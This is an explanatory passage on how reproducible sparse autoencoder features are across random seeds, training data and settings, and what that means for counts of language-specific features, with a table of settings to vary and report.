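A number called the seed determines the random values from which SAE training starts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones).

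By this standard, two SAEs for Pythia-160M, each with about 32,000 features, shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs for Llama-3-8B, each with about 131,000 features, shared 30%. Even among nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

A clear label doesn't show that a feature would reappear in another SAE, because some features without a counterpart also have good labels. One such feature fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. The closest feature in the other SAE fired on characters inside longer words, often in non-English text.

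In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. This result doesn't necessarily conflict with Paulo and Belrose's, because the study used a different model and layer type, and a looser criterion that compared only decoder directions.

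Most features reappeared in nearly every SAE or in almost none. Those that rarely reappeared fired less often and mattered less for reconstruction and prediction. They also tended to respond to surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatic labels, compared with 11.3% for the stable features. Features for fragments of Hebrew letters also respond to surface details, so they may be less stable than average. No one seems to have measured this for a particular script.

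Unstable features weren't just noise, however, because together they occupied much the same region of the model's vector space in every SAE. Each SAE divided that region differently. For example, one SAE might have separate features for the first and last bytes of Hebrew letters, while another has a feature for each common letter. Both would represent the same tokens but have different numbers of "Hebrew features".

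The amount of training text also affects how many features match between SAEs. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. In one design, the share of features with a close match in the reference rose from 2% with 5 million training tokens to 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million. The SAEs may have started from the same random values, since two of the three matched pairs the paper describes have the same feature number in both SAEs. If so, agreement between different seeds could be even lower.

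Arabic made up 0.13% of the text for Bricken and colleagues. A script with that share contributes only 650,000 of 500 million tokens, so its features may need far more text than the average feature before they become reproducible.

### What this means for counts of language-specific features

Tiny Aya's count of 226 language-specific features describes one SAE, not the model. Retraining the SAE with another seed could change both the total and which features are counted. Even similar totals would be weak evidence of stability, because two SAEs can each have about 200 such features with few in common. Paulo and Belrose's 30% can't be assumed to hold for the 226 either, since features that fire throughout a language's text may recur more often than average, and features for byte fragments may recur less often.

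A better approach is to train several SAEs and report the feature count for each, and how many features recur in all of them. If five SAEs give 9, 12, 14, 15 and 19 Hindi features, and six features recur in every one, the researcher can report "six recurring features, out of 9 to 19 per SAE", which others can check. Where individual features don't recur, the researcher can test whether the region they span recurs, as Gerasimov and colleagues did.

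Counts of neurons don't have this problem, because a trained model's neurons are fixed. The counts still depend on the thresholds and comparison texts, and retraining the language model could produce different neurons.

### What to vary and report

| Setting | Why it matters | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Activation threshold | Weak activations are often on unrelated text | Results at zero and at a higher threshold, such as 10% of the feature's maximum |
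| Dictionary width | Paulo and Belrose found less agreement between seeds in SAEs with more features | Counts at two or more widths, with the total number of features |
| Sparsity | Agreement also fell when more features were active at once | Average number of active features per token in each language |
| Layer | Agreement was lower in the early layers and the last one | Every layer searched, including those without candidates |
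| Seed | A feature may appear in only one SAE | The count for each seed and how often each candidate recurs |

The layer result complicates research on scripts, because byte features are easiest to find in the early layers and output-script features in the late ones. The type of SAE also matters. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between SAEs that used the standard sparsity penalty than between TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active.

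A few seeds give only a rough estimate of how often a feature recurs. If a feature reappears in all four retrained SAEs, its true recurrence rate could still plausibly be as low as 47%, because a feature with that rate would reappear in all four about 5% of the time.

Trying many settings also gives the researcher more chances to select a favorable result. Three thresholds, two widths, three sparsity levels, four layers and five seeds make 360 combinations, and the best of them will look better than it should. The researcher should choose the main settings before seeing the results on the second text, and report the other combinations as a range.
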